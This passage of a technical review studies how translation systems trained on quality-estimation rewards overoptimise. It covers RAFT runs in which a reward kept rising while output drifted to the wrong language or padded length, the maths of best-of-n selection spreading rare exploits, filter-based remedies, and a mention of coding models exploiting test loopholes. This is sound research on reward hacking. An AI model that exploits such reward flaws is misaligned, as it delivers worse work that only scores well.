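Long error-free translations are scarce because each added sentence is another chance for an error. If 80% of sentences are error-free, and errors in different sentences are independent, a five-sentence text is error-free with probability $0.8^5$, or about 33%. For twenty sentences the probability is about 1%. Zhang and colleagues correctly describe long error-free examples as underrepresented, but ordinary translation produces this shortage even when the data collection is sound.

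The shortage affects scores because QE models detect errors imperfectly. Training on squared error pushes a model towards predicting the average penalty among texts it cannot distinguish. When it cannot determine whether a long text contains an error, it predicts a higher penalty than it would for a short one. This prediction is reasonable for typical translations but too high for a long translation without errors.

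Larger MetricX-24 models did not show less bias, which suggests that a lack of capacity is not the cause. For translations from English, the three sizes, from smallest to largest, scored the shorter translation higher 51.6%, 53.8% and 54.7% of the time. For translations into English, the rates were 49.6%, 50.5% and 51.1%. The differences between sizes are too small to show that larger models are more biased.

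The most direct evidence comes from a change in what the model learns to predict. Zhang and colleagues trained a MetricX model on error density, which is the penalty divided by the length of the segment:

$$\text{density} = \frac{\text{penalty}}{l} .$$

When scoring, they multiplied the predicted density by $l$ to recover an ordinary penalty. People mark errors at roughly the same density in short and long texts, so length no longer helps the model predict the target. After this change, the distribution of predicted densities was nearly the same at every length, as it is in the human scores. In the test with growing passages, the bias became smaller beyond three segments.

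The new model agreed with human judgements about as well as the old one. The table shows two standard measures of this agreement, one for ranking whole translation systems and one for ranking individual translations. Higher is better for both.

| Test texts | Systems, before | Systems, after | Translations, before | Translations, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences | 86.89 | 87.76 | 58.81 | 58.87 |
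| Up to 500 tokens | 87.22 | 87.66 | 66.38 | 65.45 |
| Up to 1,000 tokens | 86.62 | 86.57 | 71.55 | 70.67 |
| Up to 2,000 tokens | 85.86 | 84.70 | 74.53 | 73.09 |

Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that reducing the bias does not lower agreement is fair for sentences but not for the longest texts, where agreement dropped by more than a point on both measures. Length normalisation should help those texts most.

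The change supports the training-data explanation, since the same kind of model behaves differently when only the training target changes. It does not remove every penalty on length, because if the model predicts even a slightly positive density $\delta$ for perfect text, the final penalty is $\delta l$, which grows with length. The explanation also covers only MetricX. CometKiwi learned from ratings that are not sums of errors, so its preference for shorter English translations may well have another cause.

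A reward based on this idea should keep the final multiplication. Suppose a translation of 20 tokens has a penalty of 2, so its density is 0.10. If the system adds 20 unnecessary tokens and the QE model counts them as one minor error, the penalty rises to 3 but the density falls to 0.075. If $l$ were the length of the translation, a reward based directly on density would favour the padded version. Dividing by the length of the source would avoid this, because the source is the same for every candidate.

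### Why one overlong output can still win

These results seem to conflict with the training failures. If QE models lean slightly towards shorter translations, we would not expect a system trained on them to drift towards output that is far too long. We would also not expect COMET-QE to score an overlong translation above a correct one, but He and colleagues report that it gave an overlong translation about whisky 5.60 and the correct one 2.84.

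Differences between the models explain part of the conflict. In the ACES tests, COMET-QE usually favoured translations with an unsupported extra phrase, but CometKiwi did not.

The pairs in the rephrasing experiment were also close in length, mostly within 20 tokens of each other in texts of a few hundred tokens. A model's behaviour in that range is a poor guide to how it will score an output several times too long. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* uses answer length to illustrate this problem. If longer answers were always better in the training data, a reward model may keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping.

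But even a single QE model could show both patterns, because a preference test measures average behaviour, while training selects the highest-scoring candidates. One round of He and colleagues' training uses 1,024 source sentences with eight candidates each, or 8,192 candidates in all. Suppose that 80 of these are overlong, each for a different source sentence, and that 79 score a little below a correct translation of the same sentence while one scores far above. In a preference test on these 80 cases, the shorter translation would score higher almost 99% of the time.

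Selection discards the 79 overlong outputs that the QE model scores low and keeps the one that it overrates. Overlong outputs fall from about 1% of the candidates to 0.1% of the selected translations, which makes the problem look smaller, but the share of the overrated kind rises eightfold, like that of the copies in the earlier example.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail* (a different group from the one that studied length), derive how much each part of the score range matters. Let $u$ be an output's rank by reward, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest, and let $g(u)$ be the true quality of outputs at that rank. For training with a penalty of strength $\beta$ on moving away from the original system, the true quality after training is

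$$\frac{\int_0^1 g(u)\, e^{u/\beta}\, du}{\int_0^1 e^{u/\beta}\, du} .$$

A smaller $\beta$ means harder optimisation. An ordinary average gives each tenth of the range a weight of 10%. With $\beta = 0.1$, this formula gives the top tenth 63% and the bottom half less than 1%. Keeping the best of eight candidates has a similar effect, since 57% of the selected candidates come from the top tenth. The formula assumes that the reward depends only on true quality. This is plainly false for a QE model, but the top scores get heavy weight with or without that assumption.

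Removing the average bias would therefore not be enough. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) considers a measure $M = G + \xi$, where $G$ is the true goal and $\xi$ is the measurement error. It proves that even when the error averages zero and has the same small variance at every level of $G$, pushing $M$ ever higher can make the expected value of $G$ fall without limit. In the example behind the proof, very large errors are rare but more likely on worse outcomes, so bad outcomes dominate among the very highest values of $M$.

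## A translation model trained on COMET-QE: how rare errors took over

The clearest record of a QE reward ruining a translation system comes from experiments that He and colleagues presented in June 2024 at NAACL, a computational linguistics conference. Earlier researchers who trained translation systems on feedback had mostly simulated that feedback by comparing the output with a reference. The few who used real human feedback had very little of it or worked in narrow settings such as online shopping. QE models looked like a way around this shortage, and three other groups were trying them as rewards at about the same time. In the first results, the reward kept rising while the translations got worse, and He and colleagues' slides present these results under the heading "Results Not as Expected".

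### Reward-ranked fine-tuning, step by step

The training method was reward-ranked fine-tuning (RAFT). Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *RAFT*, had proposed it as a simpler and more stable alternative to PPO, then the usual reinforcement learning algorithm for language models. In the translation experiments, each round had five steps:

1. Draw 1,024 source sentences from a collection of monolingual text.
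2. Sample eight candidate translations of each sentence. The sampling temperature, which controls randomness, was 0.85, slightly below the neutral value of 1.
3. Score all 8,192 candidates with the QE model.
4. Keep the highest-scoring candidate for each sentence and discard the other seven.
5. Fine-tune the system on the 1,024 selected translations as if they were correct.

The next round starts from the updated system. Over 20 rounds, the system trains on 20,480 of its own translations and no human translations.

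Dong and colleagues expected RAFT to be more robust than PPO to noise in the reward because RAFT uses only the order of the scores. It is more robust in one respect, since a candidate that ranks first by 3 points has no more influence than one that ranks first by 0.01. However, the other candidates have no influence, so seven correct translations cannot offset one copy of the source text that the reward scores too highly.

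Dong and colleagues also described an optional brake, which replaces the reward with

$$\tilde r(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{p_{\text{now}}(y \mid x)}{p_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)} .$$

An output loses reward as it becomes more probable than it was at the start of training. If its probability has risen a hundredfold, it loses about $4.6\beta$. The version of RAFT that He and colleagues used has no such penalty.

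### Twelve settings

He and colleagues ran RAFT in 12 settings, combining three QE models, two translation models and two levels of resources.

The experiments used three QE models. COMET-QE-DA was trained on direct assessments, COMET-QE-MQM is the same model after further training on MQM data, and UniTE was used without its reference input. The translation models were LLaMA-2-7B, a general language model trained mostly on English, and NLLB-200-1.3B, a smaller model built to translate among 200 languages.

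The high-resource setting covered English–Chinese and English–German, and the low-resource setting covered English–Ukrainian and Ukrainian–Czech, with both directions of each pair. Before the reward stage, the researchers fine-tuned each model on parallel text, using 2 million sentence pairs for the high-resource languages and 200,000 for the low-resource ones. Each model handled all four directions in its setting, so it had been trained to produce three languages, only one of which was correct for any given request.

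In the reward stage, NLLB trained for 20 rounds and LLaMA for 10, and NLLB's learning rate was ten times as high.

### Three scores for a sentence about whisky

He and colleagues illustrate the fault in the reward with three English-bound translations of one Chinese sentence, scored by COMET-QE-DA.

| Output | Score |
|---|---|
| "The rule of drinking Red Label Whisky:" (correct) | 2.84 |
| The same words, followed by five numbered tips on sensible drinking | 5.60 |
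| "So trinkt man Red-Label-Whisky:" (German) | 4.58 |

If these three were among the eight candidates, the correct translation could not win.

One wrong output is a list of tips, which is a natural continuation because the source looks like a heading that introduces a list, although none of the tips are in the source. The other is an idiomatic German sentence, while the correct English one is stiff. This fits the earlier stress tests, in which COMET-QE's scores depended more on how well a text read than on whether it matched the source. German was also one of the languages the high-resource system had learned to write.

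The researchers chose this example to illustrate their point, so it shows that such scores occur but not how often. They describe the mistakes as rare.

### Flat curves, then a surge

He and colleagues tracked the rates of length-ratio and off-target errors during training. In their plot, whose scale runs to 30%, both rates stay low through the early and middle rounds, then surge late. According to their poster, the collapse occurred because the QE model sometimes gives errors high scores and those errors then spread quickly through training.

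The researchers do not identify the setting, but the plot must show an NLLB run because it extends to at least round 15, and LLaMA training stopped after ten rounds.

They also plotted the reward and BLEURT, their main measure of quality, on development sets (texts set aside for checking progress). With COMET-QE-DA as the reward, three of the four runs showed overoptimisation. BLEURT rose and then fell in two of these, and fell from the start in the worst one, NLLB on the low-resource pairs. Most runs with the other two QE models also overoptimised.

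BLEURT fell immediately in the worst run, which doesn't fit easily with error rates that stay flat for many rounds. The error plot may show the high-resource NLLB run instead. If it does show the worst run, something other than these two types of error must have lowered BLEURT in the early rounds.

### How bad the results were

The next table gives average BLEURT on the test sets, multiplied by 100, before and after RAFT.

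| Reward | LLaMA, high-resource | LLaMA, low-resource | NLLB, high-resource | NLLB, low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RAFT | 67.6 | 58.6 | 61.2 | 59.4 |
| COMET-QE-DA | 69.7 | 69.6 | 61.7 | 41.4 |
| COMET-QE-MQM | 70.5 | 61.5 | 68.9 | 51.9 |
| UniTE | 69.4 | 68.6 | 61.0 | 39.4 |

BLEURT rose in eight settings, by as much as 11 points. It fell slightly in one and collapsed in the three that combined NLLB with low-resource language pairs. Someone who had trained only LLaMA could reasonably have concluded that QE rewards work well.

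Results differed widely between translation directions, which the averages don't show. These are the scores for NLLB on the low-resource pairs, before and after training with COMET-QE-DA as the reward.

| Direction | BLEURT | chrF | COMET |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–Ukrainian | 70.2 → 72.5 | 50.6 → 52.1 | 83.1 → 85.2 |
| Ukrainian–English | 62.7 → 33.2 | 45.3 → 10.2 | 71.1 → 64.7 |
| Ukrainian–Czech | 61.5 → 29.7 | 36.6 → 10.2 | 73.2 → 70.5 |
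| Czech–Ukrainian | 43.4 → 30.1 | 25.7 → 10.3 | 57.3 → 73.8 |
| Average | 59.4 → 41.4 | 39.5 → 20.7 | 71.2 → 73.6 |

Translation from English into Ukrainian improved on all three metrics, while the other three directions failed. A chrF of about 10 means the output shares hardly any character sequences with the reference. He et al. inspected the output and found severe off-target errors, but they do not report which languages it was in. English, Czech and Ukrainian are each the correct target language for one of the failed directions, so all three directions cannot have switched to the same one of these languages.

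Average COMET rose by 2.4 points during this collapse. Nearly all the rise came from Czech–Ukrainian, where COMET gained 16.5 points while BLEURT lost 13.3. He et al. suggest that COMET, like COMET-QE, overrates text in the wrong language.

For each run, the researchers reported the checkpoint (saved version) that did best on the development sets, but they do not name the metric they used to choose it. Development BLEURT fell from the start in the worst run, so choosing by BLEURT should have picked a version close to the original 59.4. The reported 41.4 suggests that they used another metric, perhaps COMET. In the runs where BLEURT rose before it fell, reporting the best checkpoint could also hide the collapse, because the test score may come from a version saved before the fall. The eight improvements in the table are therefore compatible with overoptimisation in most of the training curves.

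### Why some runs held up

With COMET-QE-DA as the reward, only the LLaMA run on the low-resource language pairs showed no overoptimisation. He et al. conjecture that the severity of overoptimisation depends on the language pairs, the reward model and the translation system at the start of the reward stage. Their experiments support these three conjectures to different degrees.

The evidence on the reward model's effect is the strongest, because some settings differ only in the reward model. High-resource NLLB gained 0.5 BLEURT points with COMET-QE-DA and 7.7 with COMET-QE-MQM. The ranking reversed for low-resource LLaMA, which gained 11.0 points with COMET-QE-DA and 2.9 with COMET-QE-MQM, so neither model is consistently safer. The 2.9-point gain is also doubtful, because chrF fell from 38.2 to 37.3 in the same run.

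The comparison of translation systems is much weaker. All the large collapses happened to NLLB, but NLLB also trained for twice as many rounds as LLaMA, at ten times the learning rate. LLaMA might have collapsed with the same settings. The high learning rate cannot be the whole explanation, though, because NLLB used the same rate in the high-resource setting and improved there with COMET-QE-MQM.

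NLLB also translated poorly in some directions before the reward stage began. On Chinese–English, it scored 15.2 chrF, against 46.3 for LLaMA. He and colleagues do not give starting error rates by direction, so degenerate outputs may already have been common in some directions. The effect of the language pairs is just as hard to isolate, because the low-resource systems also had a tenth as much parallel data, from a different source.

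The collapse also occurred under minimum risk training, which adjusts the probabilities of all eight candidates to raise the expected reward instead of keeping only the best one. With high-resource NLLB and COMET-QE-MQM, the reward again rose while quality fell.

The problem persists with newer QE models. In *Translation with Thought* (2026), a system trained only on CometKiwi or COMET scores kept a high reward while its BLEU score fell quickly, as it produced vague paraphrases or copied source tokens. *Mending the Holes* (2026) reports a training run with only a QE reward that ended with 92.43% of its output in the wrong language.

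### The arithmetic of best-of-eight selection

In the earlier example of copied source text, one round of selection made a rare error about eight times as common. Extending the calculation to several rounds shows how quickly such an error can take over. The calculation is idealised and uses round numbers, none of which come from He and colleagues' runs.

Suppose that a share $p$ of all candidates contain a certain error, and that the QE model always gives such a candidate the highest score in its set. RAFT then selects an erroneous translation unless all eight candidates are free of the error. The share of errors among the selected translations is

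$$S(p) = 1 - (1-p)^8 .$$

This is a special case of a formula in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024), which gives the probability that each possible output wins when no two outputs have the same score.

Suppose fine-tuning works perfectly, so the next round's candidates contain the error as often as the selected translations did. An error that starts in one candidate in a thousand then spreads as follows.

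| Round | Share of candidates with the error |
|---|---|
| Start | 0.1% |
| 1 | 0.8% |
| 2 | 6.2% |
| 3 | 40% |
| 4 | 98% |

Each round raises the error-free share to the eighth power, so after $t$ rounds it is $(1-p)^{8^t}$. Four rounds of best-of-eight are equivalent to drawing 4,096 candidates from the original system and keeping the best one. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes that best-of-n selection finds a rare exploit only if the exploit is probable enough to turn up in n draws. Because repeated training multiplies the effective number of draws, an exploit that is unlikely to turn up in eight can become likely after several rounds.

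Ferbach et al. (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, study a model that retrains repeatedly on its own selected outputs. They prove that one round multiplies an output's probability by less than the number of candidates, and that the process converges to the highest-reward outputs the original model could produce. Their selection rule is softer than RAFT's, since the best candidate is only the most likely to be selected, and they assume that the model imitates the selected outputs perfectly. But if a QE model gives its highest scores to degenerate outputs, the theory predicts that repeated training on its selections will eventually end in collapse, so a run that looks healthy may only have stopped before that point.

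Ferbach and colleagues also prove that mixing reference data into every round limits the drift. If correct references replaced half of the selected translations in the best-of-eight example, the error would still grow almost fourfold per round while rare, but it would level off just below 50%.

### Errors that usually lose

Real errors do not win every time. Let $q$ be the probability that an erroneous candidate scores higher than the other seven. While the error is rare, about $8p$ of the sets contain one, so the share among selected translations is about $8pq$. The error becomes more common when

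$$8pq > p, \quad\text{that is,}\quad q > \tfrac{1}{8} .$$

An average candidate wins one time in eight (12.5%), so an error spreads if it wins more often than that, even if it loses 85% of the time.

An error that always scores higher than 75% of ordinary candidates would beat seven of them with probability $0.75^7$, or about 13%, which is just over the threshold. In the ACES tests, COMET-QE gave the higher score to text in the wrong language in about 75% of pairs. Those texts were human translations, and a system's own wrong-language output would probably win less often, but the comparison shows that an error can spread even if the metric overrates it only a little.

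The threshold applies separately to each kind of error that a system can learn. In the earlier example, only one of 80 overlong candidates won. Suppose this winner belongs to a distinct kind, such as a heading continued with a list, and this kind always wins. With perfect imitation, the total share of overlong candidates would fall from 1.0% to 0.1% in the first round, then rise to 0.8%, 6%, 39% and 98%. Anyone watching only the total would see no cause for alarm in the first two rounds, because it would still be below its starting value.

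An error can also spread without being the reason for its high score. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, show that training changes the frequency of any visible trait according to an equation from evolutionary biology, the Price equation:

$$\Delta T = \operatorname{Cov}(\omega, s) .$$

Here $T$ is the average level of the trait, $s$ is 1 for an output that has it and 0 otherwise, and $\omega$ is the output's new probability divided by its old one. The trait spreads if the outputs that have it tend to gain probability, whatever the reason. In one of their experiments, a small language model answered arithmetic questions that came with a hint, and the reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. When the hints were right at least half the time, the trained model followed almost every wrong hint in the test. The German whisky sentence may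 be a similar case, in which the fluent wording earned the score and the wrong language spread with it.

### Why a surge can follow a long quiet phase

Perfect imitation makes the error spread much faster than He and colleagues observed. A round of fine-tuning with a low learning rate moves the system only part of the way towards the selected translations. If it covers a fraction $a$ of the distance, then

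$$p_{t+1} = (1-a)\,p_t + a\,S(p_t) .$$

A rare error that always wins now grows by a factor of about $1 + 7a$ per round. If it wins with probability $q$, the factor is about $1 + a(8q-1)$, so the error still grows only when $q$ is above 1/8.

| Starting share | Fraction imitated per round | After 5 rounds | After 10 | After 15 | After 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10% | 1.4% | 14% | 44% | 67% |
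| 0.1% | 5% | 0.4% | 1.9% | 7% | 20% |
| 0.01% | 10% | 0.1% | 1.9% | 17% | 48% |

The last row resembles the reported curves. The error is below 2% after ten rounds and reaches 17% five rounds later. It grows by about 70% per round throughout, but growth from 0.01% to 0.1% is invisible on a plot that runs to 30%.

The table also shows how much the length of training matters. In the last two rows, almost no candidates would contain the error after ten rounds, when LLaMA's training stopped, but 20% or 48% would after 20 rounds, depending on the row.

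Gradient training may make the quiet phase longer and the surge sharper than they are in this table. In Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics*, a softmax function turns one adjustable number per action into probabilities. Each update changes an action's number in proportion to both how far its reward exceeds the average and how probable the action already is, so rare actions get small updates.

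Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives an equation of this form for GRPO, an algorithm that compares each output's reward with the average of its group. If $\pi$ is the share of outputs that show a behaviour and $g$ is its reward advantage, then the log-odds $L$ of the behaviour change at the rate

$$\frac{dL}{dt} \propto g\,\pi(1-\pi) .$$

When a behaviour is rare, $\pi$ therefore grows at a rate proportional to $\pi^2$. Going from 0.1% to 0.2% takes about ten times as long as going from 1% to 2%, whereas in the RAFT idealisation the two doublings take about the same time.

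The equation has some support from real training. Reflection AI fitted the equation's one constant on a single run, then used the equation to predict whether unwanted behaviours would grow or shrink under different reward functions. A companion equation for the reward predicted gains across 318 runs with a correlation of 0.79. These runs trained a general assistant rather than a translation system.

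### What the arithmetic leaves out

The calculation uses the same error rate for every source sentence. If the errors come from a few difficult sentences, selection raises the error rate less. In the extreme case, where one sentence in a thousand always produces an error and the rest never do, the selected translations contain the error as often as the candidates did.

It also assumes that errors carry over from one sentence to another. In the translation runs, 20 rounds used about 20,000 source sentences out of some 84,000, so few sentences are likely to have come up more than once or twice. Overlong translations, for example, spread only if training on one made them more likely for other sentences. An error such as writing in German plausibly carries over well, but a mistranslated name probably does not, even if the QE model overrates it just as much.

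Chance matters most at the beginning. With a starting share of 0.01%, a round of 8,192 candidates contains 0.8 errors on average, and about 44% of rounds would contain none. A round without the error trains only on other outputs, which makes the error slightly rarer. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) describes this effect in models that had to learn when to give up on a key and try a hammer. When the switch was rare, training often cut its initial probability by a quarter to a half. Even so, two runs with the same configuration could end with opposite habits. He and colleagues report one result per setting, so luck may explain some of the differences between settings.

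The largest test of such predictions comes from programming. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) recorded 325 training runs in which language models could get a high reward by exploiting a loophole in the tests of their code, and measured when at least half of a model's outputs used it. Models that used the loophole more often at the start did not always reach that point sooner, and runs with identical settings reached it at different times. The learning rate, the order of the training problems and the number of samples per problem all affected the timing. More samples brought it sooner, as the arithmetic predicts, because with 16 candidates instead of eight, an error would need to win only one time in 16 to spread.

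The way a system produces its final translations can also hide an error. He and colleagues translated the test sets with beam search, which looks for the most probable output instead of sampling at random. An error could become more common among the sampled candidates for many rounds without appearing in these translations, then appear in many of them once it became the most probable output.

The winning probability $q$ is the easiest of these quantities for a trainer to change directly. He et al. stopped most of the collapse by rejecting candidates with a suspicious length or the wrong language before selection, which brings $q$ close to zero for the errors these checks detect.

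## Rejecting translations by length and language: what the penalty fixed

He et al. call their remedy RAFT+. It keeps the same training loop and QE model, but also checks the length and language of every candidate. A candidate that fails either check is rejected, however high its QE score.

### The corrected reward

Write $|y|/|x|$ for the length ratio in tokens, $[L,U]$ for the range accepted for the language pair, and $\operatorname{lang}(y)$ for the language that a language identification program assigns to the output. A candidate fails when this condition holds:

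$$C(x,y):\quad \frac{|y|}{|x|} \notin [L,U] \quad\text{or}\quad \operatorname{lang}(y) \neq \text{target language}.$$

In the printed formula for the corrected reward, a candidate that passes keeps its QE score $r(x,y)$, and one that fails gets $r(x,y) - P$, with $P$ set to $-\infty$. Taken literally, this gives failing candidates a reward of $+\infty$, so they would always win. The minus sign is a mistake. He and colleagues' poster describes adding $P$ instead, which gives the intended reward of $-\infty$.

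An infinite penalty works in RAFT because only the order of the scores matters, and the trainer doesn't need to know the QE model's scale to set it. In the whisky example, a penalty of 1 would have left the overlong translation at 4.60 and the German one at 3.58, both still above the correct translation's 2.84.

With the penalty, best-of-eight selection reduces these errors. If a share $p$ of candidates fail and the checks miss nothing, a failing candidate can be selected only when all eight fail, which happens with probability $p^8$ if candidates are independent. If a system wrote half its candidates in the wrong language, all eight would be in the wrong language for only 0.4% of sentences.

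### A range that half the training data would fail

He and colleagues set $[L,U]$ separately for each language pair, choosing a range that covers the most frequent 50% of length ratios in the parallel data from the first training stage. This appears to mean that about half of the human translations in that data would fail the rule.

That is much stricter than a check for plainly wrong lengths. Suppose a German–English translation had to have between 0.8 and 1.0 times as many words as its source. For a ten-word source, "The train to Vienna leaves an hour later today" has nine words and passes. "Today the train to Vienna will be leaving one hour later" is also correct, but it has eleven words, so it fails.

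Rejecting so many good translations may do little harm, because RAFT needs only one good candidate per sentence. If each candidate passed independently with probability 0.5, all eight would fail with probability

$$0.5^8 \approx 0.4\%,$$

or about four of the 1,024 sentences in a round. Four candidates would survive on average. He and colleagues found that the benefit of sampling more candidates levels off, so choosing from four instead of eight may not cost much.

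The candidates' results are probably not independent, though, because all eight translate the same sentence. Some sentences naturally have long or short translations, and in a short heading one extra token can change the ratio a lot. Suppose each candidate passes 90% of the time for half of the sentences and 10% of the time for the other half. The average pass rate is still 50%, but all eight candidates now fail for about 22% of sentences, or about 220 per round.

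He and colleagues do not say, in the paper or in the instructions for their code, what RAFT+ does when all eight candidates fail and, by the formula, tie at $-\infty$. If the software breaks ties by taking the first candidate, it would train the system on an arbitrary failing output. If it drops the sentence, it would leave the system untrained on sources whose translations have unusual lengths. Neither choice uses the QE score, so neither would bring back the eightfold growth of overrated errors, but the first would keep some errors in the training data.

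### What changed in the twelve settings

The table gives average BLEURT, multiplied by 100, for plain RAFT and then RAFT+.

| Reward | LLaMA, high-resource | LLaMA, low-resource | NLLB, high-resource | NLLB, low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the reward stage | 67.6 | 58.6 | 61.2 | 59.4 |
| COMET-QE-DA | 69.7 → 70.3 | 69.6 → 69.5 | 61.7 → 63.1 | 41.4 → 65.9 |
| COMET-QE-MQM | 70.5 → 70.9 | 61.5 → 64.8 | 68.9 → 69.4 | 51.9 → 65.6 |
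| UniTE | 69.4 → 70.1 | 68.6 → 69.0 | 61.0 → 60.5 | 39.4 → 65.8 |

The three collapses disappeared with RAFT+, which finished 14 to 26 points above plain RAFT in those settings and more than 6 points above the starting system. With COMET-QE-DA as the reward, chrF for low-resource NLLB was 49.8 with RAFT+, compared with 20.7 with plain RAFT and 39.5 at the start. This is good evidence that length and language errors caused most of the damage, since the two runs differ only in whether such outputs could be selected.

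Elsewhere the checks made much less difference, with a median gain of half a point over plain RAFT. The largest gain was 3.3 points, for low-resource LLaMA with COMET-QE-MQM. Plain RAFT had lowered chrF slightly in that setting, but RAFT+ raised it from 38.2 to 43.0.

The strict length rule may also have made some translations worse. On English–Chinese, RAFT+ scored below plain RAFT in all six comparisons, by 0.1 to 1.0 points. English–Ukrainian, the one low-resource NLLB direction that had improved without the checks, lost 1.0 to 1.4 points with each of the three rewards. The rule could have caused these drops by rejecting good translations, but each model handles four directions, so a change in one may affect the others.

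During training with COMET-QE-DA, development BLEURT rose steadily in all four RAFT+ runs. The reward grew more slowly than under plain RAFT, and in one run it fell. That would make sense if the system had been producing some faulty translations that the QE model overrated, because removing them would lower the average reward while improving the translations.

### How much of the gain comes from the QE model

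He and colleagues do not report a run that applies the checks and then picks a passing candidate at random. Some of the improvement over the starting system could therefore come from the filter alone, especially for NLLB, which translated poorly in several directions to begin with. They also do not test the length and language checks separately. The severe off-target errors they found in the collapsed output suggest that the language check accounted for much of the penalty's effect there.

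The choice of QE model also matters. With the same starting system and checks, high-resource NLLB reached 69.4 with COMET-QE-MQM but only 60.5 with UniTE.

Another comparison suggests that filtering is not enough. He et al. continued training the low-resource LLaMA system on up to 3 million further sentence pairs, after removing pairs with length or language errors. The extra data brought no consistent improvement, while RAFT+ did much better with about 10,000 source sentences and no translations. He et al. suspect that the automatically collected pairs were of low quality.

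RAFT+ can only choose among translations that the system already produces. In tests with three sizes of NLLB, larger models gained more. A 600-million-parameter model trained only on 80 million sentence pairs, without NLLB's pretraining, did not benefit.

### The setting that still got worse

High-resource NLLB with UniTE as the reward started at 61.2 and fell to 61.0 with plain RAFT and 60.5 with RAFT+. He et al. suspect errors unrelated to length or language but do not identify them.

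The losses were almost entirely in translation into English. German–English fell from 52.5 to 50.3 and Chinese–English from 48.4 to 47.1, while English–German rose slightly. With COMET-QE-MQM as the reward, the same system reached 71.8 on German–English under the same checks. The system could therefore produce much better English translations, and enough of them passed the checks. UniTE apparently did not rank them first, which supports He and colleagues' explanation.

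Progress was also uneven in the successful runs. NLLB improved greatly when translating into English but hardly at all from English into German or Chinese. He et al. suggest that the model puts its capacity where the reward rises fastest. That is hard to reconcile with RAFT, which selects one translation per source sentence and gives no extra weight to a large reward. A simpler explanation is that the directions from English had less room to improve, since they started with BLEURT scores of 74.8 and 69.1.

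### Errors that pass both checks

A hallucination is fluent output whose content does not come from the source. If the source is the sentence about the delayed train, the output "The museum in Vienna opens an hour later today" is in the right language and has a normal length ratio, so neither check rejects it. Only the QE model can catch the error, but in tests by Karpinska et al., COMET-QE did no better than chance at telling a correct translation from a translation of another sentence. He et al. say that RAFT+ does not solve the problem of hallucinations.

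The vague paraphrases in *Translation with Thought* would probably pass too. As part of its remedy, that project penalises the share of repeated word sequences. This detects repetition more directly than the length ratio, which can look normal when a translation repeats one phrase and leaves out another.

Partial copying is also hard to catch, because a detector that assigns one language to the whole output may accept an English sentence with a few German words left in it.

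The language check depends on the detector. He and colleagues used lingua, an open-source program that combines rules about alphabets with statistics on sequences of one to five characters. Its documentation reports these results for German:

| Text | Average length | Correctly identified |
|---|---|---|
| Single words | 9 characters | 74.2% |
| Word pairs | 18 characters | 93.9% |
| Sentences | 111 characters | 99.7% |

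Language identification is easy for ordinary German sentences but harder for very short outputs. It wrongly flags sentences too rarely to matter when seven other candidates are available.

Missed errors matter more, especially when they follow a pattern. Suppose the detector misses 1% of wrong-language outputs and every missed one wins its set. If the misses are random, the share of wrong-language text falls to about 8% of its previous level in one round, because each set has eight candidates and the detector has a 1% chance of missing each wrong-language one. But if the detector always misses one kind of output, such as text that mixes two languages, the system can learn to produce that kind, and its share grows eightfold per round, just as it would without a check.

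Coverage is a harder limit, because the current version of lingua supports 75 languages while NLLB translates among 200. Lingua cannot identify a target language it doesn't support, so every candidate fails and the rule gives no basis for choosing between them.

Language detectors with wider coverage exist, but they are often unreliable for less common languages. Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues (2026), in *CommonLID*, had speakers of 109 languages and varieties label lines of web text, then tested eight popular detectors on those lines and on five other collections. No detector did well on every kind of text, and the older tests had overestimated accuracy on web text for many languages. Most of the available training text for many rare languages is religious, so a detector may be weak on news or conversation. RAFT+ may not carry over to such languages, as He and colleagues acknowledge.

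### When the penalty has to be finite

RAFT can use an infinite penalty because it discards the losing candidates. Minimum risk training uses all eight, and He and colleagues had much less success with it. For each source sentence, it lowers the weighted sum

$$\sum_{y} w(y)\,\big[1 - r(x,y)\big], \qquad w(y) \propto p(y \mid x)^{0.005}.$$

The tiny exponent makes the weights nearly equal. A candidate that is ten billion times less probable than another gets a weight only 11% lower. Training then makes candidates with above-average rewards more probable and the others less probable.

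A single reward of $-\infty$ would make the sum infinite, so He and colleagues subtracted 1 from the reward of each failing candidate. They could not get this version to converge stably and saw no meaningful improvement.

They do not establish why, but the strict length range is a plausible cause. When RAFT+ rejects a good translation, it ignores it, whereas the minimum-risk version trains the system to make that translation less likely. Half of human translations would fail the length range, so it produces many such cases. A penalty of 1 could also be too small for some overrated errors, as it would be for the whisky example, although that example used COMET-QE-DA and the minimum-risk runs used COMET-QE-MQM.

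More recent projects often use GRPO, which also needs finite rewards. For $K$ candidates with rewards $r_1,\dots,r_K$, it computes each candidate's advantage as

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r)}{\operatorname{std}(r) + \varepsilon},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. In Shen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *PEGRL*, translations that repeat themselves excessively or exceed a token limit get a reward of −1. The ordinary reward combines CometKiwi with a score for overlap with a reference, and neither part goes below 0, so a flagged output always ranks last.

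In GRPO, even a well-placed penalty weakens the signal that separates good translations from better ones. Suppose seven candidates score around 0.80 and the eighth gets −1. The standard deviation is then about 0.6, so a 0.02 difference in score between two good translations becomes a difference of only 0.03 in advantage. If the eighth candidate had been ordinary and the standard deviation 0.02, the difference in advantage would have been about 1. With one flagged output in the group, most of the update therefore trains the model to avoid that output.

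### A 2026 study without length or language checks

In May 2026, Garcia-Estrada, Escolano and Fonallosa (2026), in *Reference-Free Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning for MT*, applied GRPO to two sizes of NLLB, including a 1.3-billion-parameter version. They trained it to translate from English into 13 languages, using only source sentences. Their reward is the average of two scores:

$$r(x,y) = \tfrac12\big(r_{\text{LaBSE}}(x,y) + r_{\text{CometKiwi}}(x,y)\big).$$

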